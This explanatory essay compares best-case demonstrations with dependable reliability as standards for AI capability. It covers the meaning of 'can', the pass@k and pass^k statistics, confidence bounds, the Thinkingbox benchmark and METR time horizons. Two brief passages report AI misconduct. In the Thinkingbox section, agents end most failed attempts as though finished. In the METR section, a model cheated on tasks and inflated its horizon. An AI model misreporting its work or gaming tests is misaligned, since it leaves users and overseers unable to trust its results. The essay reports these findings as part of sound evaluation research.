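# Best-case demonstrations and dependable reliability as standards for judging AI capability

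## What the two standards are and why people disagree about them

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are hard to settle, partly because people who disagree about its future tend to disagree about its present state too. One remedy is to agree on a signpost, which is an observation named in advance that would count for or against a claim about where AI is heading. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to do much of today's office work within a few years might name as a signpost an AI agent doing a month's bookkeeping for a small company by the end of 2027. (An agent is an AI model running inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row.) A doubter may accept the same signpost. They need to name it in advance because afterward each could interpret the evidence to fit what they already believed.

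The bookkeeping signpost doesn't specify how often the agent must get the books right, or with how much help. Two opposing standards could fill that gap. A peak demonstration is the best result a system has produced, regardless of how many attempts or how much money or help it took. Dependable reliability is success on nearly every attempt under ordinary conditions of use. The standards differ in both the success rate and the conditions they require. An agent that got the books right every time, but only with a specialist rewriting its instructions for each client and a computing bill larger than a bookkeeper's salary, would meet the peak standard but not the dependable one.

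Suppose now that the agent attempts the same month's books ten times from the same files, and an accountant finds five sets correct. Someone could reasonably say that the agent can do the job, because it has done it five times without help. Someone else could reasonably say that it can't, because the company's owner couldn't file the accounts unless someone checked every set, and most employers would say that a human bookkeeper who got half the months wrong can't keep books. These two people disagree about whether the agent can do the job even though they agree on the outcome of every run.

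One such dispute began in May 2026, after METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, published its result for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the model completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly sixteen hours, and that enthusiasts online took this as a sign of takeoff. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus accepted the measurement for the sake of argument but objected that it required success only half the time.

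### The ambiguity of "can"

Philosophers were arguing about the word "can" long before anyone tested a language model. In *Ifs and Cans* (1956), J. L. Austin argued against the idea that "I can do X" means "I shall succeed in doing X if I try". He describes missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He did try, so the proposed meaning is wrong. He does not mean that he would have holed it on a smoother green, because he is talking about the conditions exactly as they were. He adds that further experiments may confirm his belief that he could have done it that time, although he did not. Austin considers the objection that something must have caused the miss, so he could not have holed the putt after all. He says a modern belief in science may push us to agree, but the ordinary notion of "can" is older than that belief, and in that ordinary sense an ability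 is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion".

Five failures therefore do not by themselves prove that the bookkeeping agent is unable to do the task. A language model arguably fits Austin's picture better than a golfer does. The software around the model usually picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same model can succeed once and fail the next time on the same files, with only the draw having changed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a technical paper on using test failures to guide training, similarly cautions that one failed item is "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and may reflect accidental instability, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answer.

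But the putt example supports the best-case standard less than it seems to. Austin can say he could have holed the putt presumably because he holes nearly all putts of that length, and the further experiments he has in mind are more putts. Someone who sinks half of them has a much weaker claim. The example is a reason not to write off a mostly reliable system for one slip, but it is little reason to credit a system that fails half the time.

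Successes can also be doubted as evidence of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts Anthony Kenny's case of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. Kenny concludes that doing a thing does not show the ability to do it. In the same survey, Alfred Mele distinguishes a simple sense of ability, in which a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it, from intentional ability, which the person lacked because it requires some control over the outcome. How much control it requires is disputed, and may be a matter of degree. Austin remarks in passing that, in ordinary English, it does follow from a man's doing something that he has the ability to do it. Philosophers disagree here in roughly the same way as people who argue about AI.

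Whether a success was luck depends heavily on the task. Getting five out of ten right when sorting genuine vases from forgeries would show no skill, since flipping a coin would do as well on average. But a month's accounts can go wrong in a great many ways. Even if blind guessing produced a correct set once in a thousand tries, it would produce five or more correct sets in ten only about once in four trillion series of ten. So the bookkeeping agent, unlike the die-roller, has some skill but uses it erratically, and everyday speech doesn't settle whether that counts as being able to do the job.

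Austin also noticed that "can" sometimes refers to ability and sometimes to opportunity. A man who "could have read *Emma*" last night but had no copy had the ability but not the opportunity. A tennis player who could have smashed a lob, had he been any good at the smash, lacked only the ability. A person can do something in what Austin calls the "all-in" sense only if he has both, here and now. People who cite a peak demonstration generally mean that an AI has the ability. A firm deciding whether to hand its bookkeeping to an AI means "can" in the all-in sense, given the staff, software and budget the firm has.

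The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin give the most developed account of what "can" should mean for AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In the full version, there must be some set of background conditions (instructions, settings, surrounding software) in which, across many instances of the task, the model's output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

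Some people demand reliability because of cases like UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. UNIFORM has some chance of giving any correct answer that a real model has ever given. If one success were enough to show a capability, UNIFORM would count as able to do nearly everything.

Saying that a model is "trying" doesn't assume it has a mind. An evaluator tests for trying by changing the input and observing the output. A model that answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34 counts as trying to add if its answer changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question fails this test, even though its answer is correct. The clause also helps the model, because an evaluator discards runs in which the model was doing something else, such as refusing.

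Suppose that in two of the failed runs on the ten sets of accounts, the agent declined to open files marked confidential and wrote a note about privacy instead. Harding and Sharadin's procedure excludes those runs, so the record becomes five out of eight. The evaluator then varies the conditions, for example by providing clearer instructions, a worked example or a calculator. If the agent gets nearly every set right under some such conditions, it has the capability, and the original five out of ten reflected poor conditions. If it doesn't do so under any conditions, it lacks the capability, however good the five correct sets were.

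On Harding and Sharadin's account, capability means reliable success, as skeptics hold, but proponents can choose the conditions. This makes a capability easier to prove than to rule out, because one set of conditions that produces reliable success is enough to prove it, while a long search that fails to find such conditions may simply have missed them. The account gives no number for "reliably". Harding and Sharadin say in a note that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones, such as producing hate speech, a single case might be cause for concern. They accept that in one sense a model that has done something must have been capable of it, but they think evaluators are interested in a different sense. They add that for many practical purposes, people care most about the narrower question of what a model can do in the setting where it will actually work. That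 is close to the standard of dependable reliability.

Technical definitions shift the disagreement to the choice of definition and threshold. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance stays significantly above a baseline and survives small rewordings of the task. The bookkeeping agent would probably qualify, since the baseline for guessing is close to zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of success: practically zero, above a threshold for reliable solution, or somewhere in between. The threshold can be any number above zero, up to and including one. The agent would have the capability if the threshold were 0.4 but not if it were 0.95.

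On another respectable view, both speakers are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory, introduced by David Lewis and refined by Angelika Kratzer, that the truth of an ability claim depends on the context in which someone makes it. Jane, whose bicycle was stolen this morning, can ride a bicycle if the question is about her skills, but not if the question is how she will get home. This theory seems to best explain the disagreement about the ten sets of accounts. But it doesn't help someone who has to rule on a signpost, because the two parties interpret the same sentence in different contexts.

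### The case for each side

Marcus makes the skeptics' central claim, that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and that a test requiring 50% success does not address it. The underlying complaint is about selection. A developer who publishes one impressive run has usually chosen it, and a viewer cannot tell from that run alone whether the system succeeds ninety times in a hundred or only once. Harding and Sharadin observe that evaluators already give such "cherry-picked" examples less weight for this reason.

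A deeper argument is that erratic success may be a sign that the system lacks the ability being tested. Someone who understands bookkeeping does not get the March accounts right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, so a system that does may be doing something that only overlaps with bookkeeping. Harding and Sharadin describe a precedent in work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shallow rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped on examples built to defeat those rules. If today's failures have a similar source, further development of the same kind might raise scores for years without producing a system that people can leave unsupervised. Skeptics can also cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*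 (2026), which found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy.

The argument from symptoms is suggestive, but it proves less than the people who use it want. Skilled people are also erratic when they are tired or hurried, and BERT's failures were systematic, so a test could target them. An evaluator has to find out case by case whether an agent's failures are systematic in that way or random.

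Proponents of the best-case standard point out that skeptics have often said no system built in the current way will ever do a certain task. One genuine counterexample refutes that universal claim, whatever the success rate. A skeptic who says "never" one year and "only half the time" the next has given up the original claim, and proponents can fairly expect the skeptic to acknowledge this. A demonstration doesn't count as a counterexample if a person supplied the hard step or the model repeated an answer from its training data.

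They add that success rates usually rise after a first success, which is plausible for at least two reasons. In one common form of training, a program checks the model's answers and strengthens whatever the model did in the runs that came out right. The program has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds, but it does if the model succeeds in one run out of twenty. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, which concerns this kind of training, therefore treats tasks the model can do sometimes but not reliably as the frontier of its learning. Rates can also rise without training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes capabilities a model lacks from latent ones, which better prompting or steering can bring out. A first success is some evidence that the capability is at least latent.

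It is less clear how far this argument holds, because a mechanism for improvement doesn't determine how fast or how far a system will improve. Its success rate can climb quickly to 80% and then stall. Marcus compares people who extrapolate from recent progress to parents who see a baby double its weight in four months and expect the doubling to continue until college. The comparison is fair to make against anyone who projects a trend indefinitely, but it is weaker against the modest expectation that the successor to a system that succeeds half the time today will do better.

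The two sides' best arguments are compatible. An agent might do something this year that people had called impossible for AI, and still be useless to accounting firms for the next five years. The disagreement persists largely because people use the same indicator to support different claims.

### Three claims a signpost may support

Sometimes the claim is only that AI can do a task at all, or that systems of the present type can. Suppose a doubter had said that no language model would ever close a company's books unaided. If a model then closed five sets of books out of ten correctly, those five would count directly against his claim, and the five failures may not matter. But he could reply that he meant possible at a price someone would pay, or across many kinds of companies, in which case the success rate and the conditions would matter again.

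The signpost may instead stand in for the economic claim that AI will replace bookkeepers, lower the price of their work or raise output. That claim depends on what thousands of firms do with the agent over many ordinary months. The same five correct sets out of ten could matter very little if finding the bad ones takes as long as doing the books, or a good deal if a quick check exposes them and another run costs pennies.

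When the claim is that a system is dangerous, how much its success rate matters depends on how it could cause harm. If the agent's job were to break into a company's payment system instead of keeping its books, and it could keep trying, it might need only one success, and five in ten would be far more than enough. That rate would help it less if failed attempts alerted the defenders. But if an agent already controls payments with no one watching, the harm comes from the runs that fail, so a lower success rate makes it more dangerous.

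## How to count successes over repeated attempts

The bookkeeping agent got five sets of books right in ten attempts, and a 50% success rate is only one way to score that record. Evaluators use three measures, all based on p, the probability that a single attempt at a particular task succeeds.

Pass@1, the per-attempt success rate, is simply p for one task. For a whole test it is the average of p over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

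pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed:

pass^k = p^k

If p is one half, the bookkeeping agent has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%. As k increases, pass@k approaches 100% on any task the agent can ever do, and pass^k approaches zero on any task it ever fails. A score therefore means little unless k matches the intended use, such as the number of tries someone will pay for or the number of months in a row the books have to be right. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 12% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row, and it would need a success rate of about 96.6% to have an even chance.

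The two measures come from different kinds of work. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit the standard estimate of pass@k to Mark Chen and colleagues, who in 2021 were testing models that write computer code. They credit pass^k to Shunyu Yao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A programmer can often run ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, but a customer-service agent usually has only one conversation in which to help a customer.

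### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator sees c successes in n runs, and the obvious step is to put c/n in place of p in the formulas above, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. The alternative is to take every possible group of k runs out of the n and count the share of groups with the right outcome. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a (zero if b is larger than a), the combinatorial estimates are:

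pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The combinatorial and plug-in methods can give very different estimates. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing agents on simulated customers with different personalities, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. Only one of the 45 ways to pick eight of those runs leaves out both failures, so the combinatorial estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. For pass@8 the two methods nearly agree, at 100% and 99.9997%.

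Milletarì and Kundu explain the gap. The combinatorial estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the ten-run experiment would be the true p^k. The plug-in estimate of pass^k is too high on average, because a lucky batch of runs raises the kth power by more than an equally unlucky batch lowers it. If the true success rate were 80%, the true pass^8 would be 16.8%, but plug-in estimates from ten runs would average 28.7%.

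The combinatorial estimate of pass^8 is unbiased, but it can still be inaccurate in any one experiment. With ten runs, it can take only four values: 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight, and zero after seven or fewer. Agarwal and colleagues interpret their 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support that interpretation.

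The same instability appears in their real data. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each pairing of a task with a simulated personality. When the task was to check whether a customer was eligible for a refund, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs (88% or 94%), depending on the personality. The resulting pass^8 was 23% for 14 successes and 50% for 15, so one extra failure more than halved the score. An evaluator who wants a stable pass^8 needs many more than 8 runs per task, and should state which estimator produced the figure.

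### Two agents that both score 50%

A test normally contains many tasks, and the evaluator has to compute pass@k or pass^k for each task before averaging. Applying the formulas to the average success rate can give a badly wrong answer. For example, two agents can both have a pass@1 of 50% when an erratic agent succeeds half the time on every task and a split agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

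| | Erratic agent | Split agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@20 | 99.9999% | 50% |
| pass^20 | 0.0001% | 50% |

The erratic agent is valuable wherever someone can easily recognize a correct result. It can do almost any task, and it needs two attempts per success on average. But nobody can trust it to do important work unsupervised. If it kept the books for twenty companies, each company would get about six bad months a year, and no one could predict which months.

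The split agent gains nothing from retries, but it is useful because it always gets the same half of the work right. An accounting firm that has found out which ten of its twenty clients the agent can handle could give it those ten and stop checking. This advantage depends on the work recurring. For someone who brings a single new task and doesn't know which half it falls in, the two agents are equally likely to succeed.

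These agents are the two extremes. For a given pass@1, an agent with the same success rate on every task has the lowest possible pass^k and the highest possible pass@k. If an agent instead always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures equal pass@1. An evaluator can therefore use the scores to tell roughly where a real agent lies between the extremes.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents three attempts at each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests for it or reorganizing it. In Codex, OpenAI's harness (the software that turns a model into an agent), GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 43.5% and succeeded on all three attempts at 29.2% of tasks. If its success rate had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been about 8%, so GPT-5.4 was somewhat closer to the split agent than to the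 erratic one.

Raghavendra and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in a bare harness that offered only a command line. Its pass@1 was 38.0%, but it still succeeded three times out of three on 28.9% of tasks. OpenAI's harness thus raised pass@1 by five and a half points but added only about one task to those the model completed on all three attempts. Three attempts per task are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a change can improve the average without making an agent more dependable.

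METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that METR predicted an even chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR says the result is somewhere between GPT-5 being able to do half of such tasks and having a 50% chance on each. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

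METR's standard procedure is six runs per task, so "always" presumably means six out of six. This is a fairly weak test, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task gets six out of six about a quarter of the time. With more runs, GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some tasks in the "always" third and succeed occasionally on some in the "never" third. The share of tasks on which its results vary is therefore likely to be more than a third.

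### Thinkingbox: 18 models, 20 attempts at each task

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment of this kind in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, first appeared in August 2026, and they later extended it to newer models. It consists of 507 office workflows, split almost evenly among an online retailer, a hotel company, a car insurer, a digital bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and personnel desk. They modeled the workflows on confidential support cases from real companies but invented all the people and records.

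In a typical task, an employee asks to be enrolled in her remaining onboarding courses. The agent has to look up which courses she is already taking, add only the missing ones, and leave her support ticket open until she finishes. The small model GPT-5.4-mini plays the user and reveals some of the necessary facts only when asked. The agent also has to follow a company policy manual.

At the end of each attempt, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The agent can take any route to that state. It fails if any record has a wrong value, if a required change is missing, or if it has changed something it shouldn't have, for example by enrolling the employee twice. On 30 of the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini also checks the agent's final message, for instance to make sure it doesn't disclose confidential information. Before the next attempt, the software restores the database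 to its starting state.

Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, or 10,140 attempts per model. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks failed all 20 times | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |
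| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 54 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra is about as close as real systems come to the split agent, and Kimi-K3 to the erratic agent. Their per-attempt success rates differ by less than one point, well within the margin of error. But Kimi-K3 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 408 of the 507 tasks, compared with only 129 for Astra. A company that compared them on pass@1 alone would think them interchangeable. Astra would be a far better choice for a fixed set of routine requests, but Kimi-K3 would be better if the company could reliably check results and afford to retry.

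The ranking of the 18 models changes with the measure. Kimi-K3 is sixth on pass@1, first on pass@20 and sixth on pass^20. Astra is fifth on pass@1, eleventh on pass@20 and second on pass^20. Claude Opus 5 leads on pass@1 and pass^20 but is ninth on pass@20, behind several models that are much weaker on a single attempt. Someone naming the best model for office work could justify choosing either Claude Opus 5 or Kimi-K3, depending on the measure they used.

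Li and colleagues use the plug-in estimate for pass^20 because the combinatorial estimate is zero for every task with fewer than 20 successes, so it barely separates the weaker models. Their figure for Claude Opus 5 seems to be an exception, since it equals the share of tasks the model passed all 20 times (241 out of 507). Applying this stricter count to the other models lowers Astra to 45.6% and Kimi-K3 to 13.4%, but the top three stay in the same order.

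A task that a model fails 20 times might be faulty, with a wrong answer key or a missing tool. Kimi-K3 completed 476 of the tasks at least once, so at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never completed can be completed with the same tools and instructions. Checking for faulty tasks is a good use for pass@k even when nobody plans to retry anything.

A user can get Kimi-K3's 93.9% only if they can tell which of the 20 attempts succeeded, and the agents' behavior is a poor guide to that. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by twelve of the models. In 81% of them, the agent changed something in the records and then ended the attempt normally, as if it had finished the job. A user who kept retrying until the agent reported success would usually stop at a wrong result.

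Li and colleagues don't claim that their tasks are a representative sample of office work, and they left out any task with more than one defensible outcome. The simulated user is always patient and never changes its mind, which probably raises the agents' scores. But an automated audit flagged about 6% of its replies for unsupported claims, and human reviewers upheld about half of the flags they checked, so the simulated user may have caused some of the failures. Its wording also varied between attempts, so pass^20 here reflects how agents handle different phrasings as well as their own randomness. For 477 of the tasks, no one checked what the agent told the user, so an agent could pass even if it described its work incorrectly.

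Thinkingbox also gives some evidence about how the measures change when a model improves. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on similar but separate tasks, rewarding it whenever the final database was correct, and its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training, they found that pass^5 and pass^20 had also risen, but they couldn't distinguish the change in pass@5 or pass@20 from zero. The training apparently made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do sometimes, without enabling it to do many new ones. This fits the proponents' argument that training can build on a first success, although the evidence comes from only one model on one benchmark.

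Pass^k measures only consistency, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside robustness, predictability and safety.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and never succeeds. This doesn't prove that its success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, which gives what statisticians call 95% confidence. The highest rate that survives satisfies:

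(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". If n runs produce no successes, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 failures in a row, for example, it could still be 3%. The approximation is slightly too high for small n. After ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

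The rule works equally well in reverse, with failures in place of successes. An agent that has succeeded n times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n. To show a success rate of 99%, the failure rate must be at most 1%, which requires about 300 straight successes (299, to be exact). The exact numbers for other rates are:

| Success rate to show | Straight successes required |
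|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

An agent that fails once can still demonstrate 99% reliability, but it needs 473 runs in total, more than if it had never failed.

A system also has to be considerably better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would complete 299 runs without a failure only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 99.9% would do so 74% of the time. Many systems that meet the stated standard are therefore likely to fail such a test.

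The rule assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance and counted all of them. Fourteen straight successes show a success rate of at least 80% if those fourteen runs were the whole experiment. They show much less if a developer kept going until a streak appeared, because an agent that succeeds exactly 80% of the time needs only about 109 attempts on average to produce a streak of fourteen.

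For a single task, these limits leave considerable uncertainty. Six successes in six attempts, as in METR's procedure, are compatible with a success rate as low as 61%. Twenty in twenty, as in Thinkingbox, are compatible with a rate as low as 86%, though an agent with that rate would have only a 5% chance of succeeding twenty more times in a row. Results from a large group of tasks give stronger evidence about the group as a whole. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks on every attempt, and if its true success rate on most of them had been 86%, it would have needed thousands of similar tasks to produce so many perfect records. Its rate on most of the 241 must therefore be well above 86%, but the data don't show on which ones.

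When an agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others, the interval for its success rate needs both a lower and an upper bound. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. The standard exact 95% interval runs from about 7%, the success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. (The Wilson interval, a common approximation, gives 11% to 60%.) The agent might therefore usually succeed, or it might fail nine times in ten. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the exact interval narrows to between 21% and 40%.

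The interval for the bookkeeping agent's five successes in ten runs is 19% to 81%. For eight in ten, it is 44% to 97%, which puts pass^8 anywhere between 0.15% and 82%. The difference between 2.2% and 16.8% is small compared with that range, and disagreements over a handful of runs are often about differences due to chance.

More runs can't make up for too few tasks. Suppose that an evaluator runs an agent N times on each of M tasks, drawn at random from some kind of work, and averages the results. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of that average is:

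V/M + W/(M × N)

Here V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the randomness within each task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs on each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent would have given 2.5 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

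Some published margins of error contain this mistake. Raghavendra and colleagues give GPT-5.4's score on SWE Atlas a margin of 3.3 points, which they computed from individual attempts. For a claim about coding work in general, the margin could be as wide as 5.8 points, depending on how consistently the model passes or fails each task. For a claim about only the 284 tasks tested, differences between tasks add no uncertainty, and enough extra runs can make the estimate as precise as needed.

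Three hundred correct runs on one company's March accounts show 99% reliability only on those accounts. To show it for bookkeeping in general, an evaluator would do better to draw 300 different sets of accounts at random and have the agent attempt each one once. The rule of three then applies directly, because each attempt is an independent draw from the whole range of work. But with one attempt per task, the evaluator can't tell an agent that is inconsistent on every task from one that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, unless the agent succeeds or fails almost every time.

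## How to read a success rate against task length

A success rate averaged over a whole test doesn't show how performance changes with task length. A bookkeeping agent might reconcile one bank statement almost every time but seldom close a full year's accounts, and its average would depend mostly on how many tasks of each length the test contained. A time horizon avoids this by relating success to task length. It also puts the two standards in the same unit, because one set of runs gives a long horizon at 50% success and a much shorter one at 80%.

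### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours of human work. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

The next step is to find out how long each task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, a researcher estimates its length.

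METR then puts the model in a harness and adjusts the setup on a small, separate set of tasks. On the main suite, it does six independent runs per task, limiting the time and the amount of text the model can process in each. METR's March 2026 analysis of the statistics gives eight runs as typical. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, a problem that affected the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Every run counts as a pass or a fail.

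Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and fails. It assumes that each model has a 50% horizon h and a slope β, and that its probability p of completing a task that takes a person time t satisfies:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left-hand side is the odds of success. When t equals h, the odds are even. The slope β determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

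If task length is on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve that falls from nearly 100% on the shortest tasks to nearly zero on the longest. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. At 80% the odds are four to one, so:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon, h, is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With the same h and a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is only 12 minutes.

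METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model does better on tasks so long that it usually fails them. Those extra successes flatten the whole curve, including the part that describes short tasks.

### What a horizon does not mean

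A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

Separate jobs do not add up to a longer task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A year of routine accounts for twelve unrelated clients is likewise a series of short tasks. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. Tracing one discrepancy through a year of linked accounts might also be a long task.

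The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the company's systems might finish a two-hour METR task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon covers less of an experienced employee's work than it seems.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes in visual computer use. For some work, length may not predict success at all. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, the success rate didn't correlate with a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR's author says he still doesn't know why.

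Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. On real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents at OpenAI succeeded 46% of the time in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

A company can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than the model's 50% horizon. If errors are costly and hard to spot, METR's author says, a task may be worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

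### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It gave a lower bound because it considers longer measurements unreliable with the task suite it was using. The 80% horizon was much shorter, at 4 hours according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" METR's graph, meaning that the tasks had become too easy to measure the limits of the best models. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, which he called an arbitrary threshold. He argued that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%.

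Wildeford and Marcus can both be right. To find where success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and its suite had none longer than 30 hours. The relevant tasks are shorter for higher success rates. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80% imply a slope of 1, meaning that the odds of success halve when task length doubles. A 95% success rate is odds of 19 to 1, so the 95% horizon would be 16/19 of an hour, or about 50 minutes. The suite has many tasks longer than that, but this doesn't guarantee a good measurement, since it takes 59 successes in a row to show a 95% success rate and the suite doesn't have many tasks close to any one length.

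The 50% level is arbitrary from an employer's point of view, but it makes sense statistically because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. Near the middle of the curve, an evaluator sees plenty of successes and failures, and one faulty task changes the estimate only slightly.

A longer 50% horizon is some evidence of greater reliability on shorter tasks, so Marcus goes too far in saying that a graph with a 50% threshold doesn't address reliable performance "at all". Suppose a model's 50% horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours while its slope stays at 1. Its odds of completing a one-hour task then rise from 1:1 to 16:1, which takes its success rate on that task from 50% to 94%.

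A longer 50% horizon isn't conclusive evidence of greater reliability, because the slope can change too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but that its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Reliability didn't improve by a similar amount, at least on METR's estimates, so Marcus has good reason to ask for the higher thresholds.

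METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short and therefore harder to design and time. The result would also depend heavily on methodological choices and any broken tasks. METR's author estimates that each band of task length would need about 300 highly diverse tasks, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. That matches the 299 straight successes that the rule of three requires, and METR's entire suite, across all lengths, has fewer tasks than that. The limit on faulty tasks matters just as much, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible due to mistakes in the test, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

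These are sound reasons not to publish a figure, but they don't show how the 99% horizon is changing. METR expects it to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons because those two trends are so similar. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve and must grow by the same factor unless the slope changes. The matching trends show that the slope had not changed much over the years. But one slope describes the whole curve, so it can't show separately whether rare failures on easy tasks are becoming rarer at the same pace.

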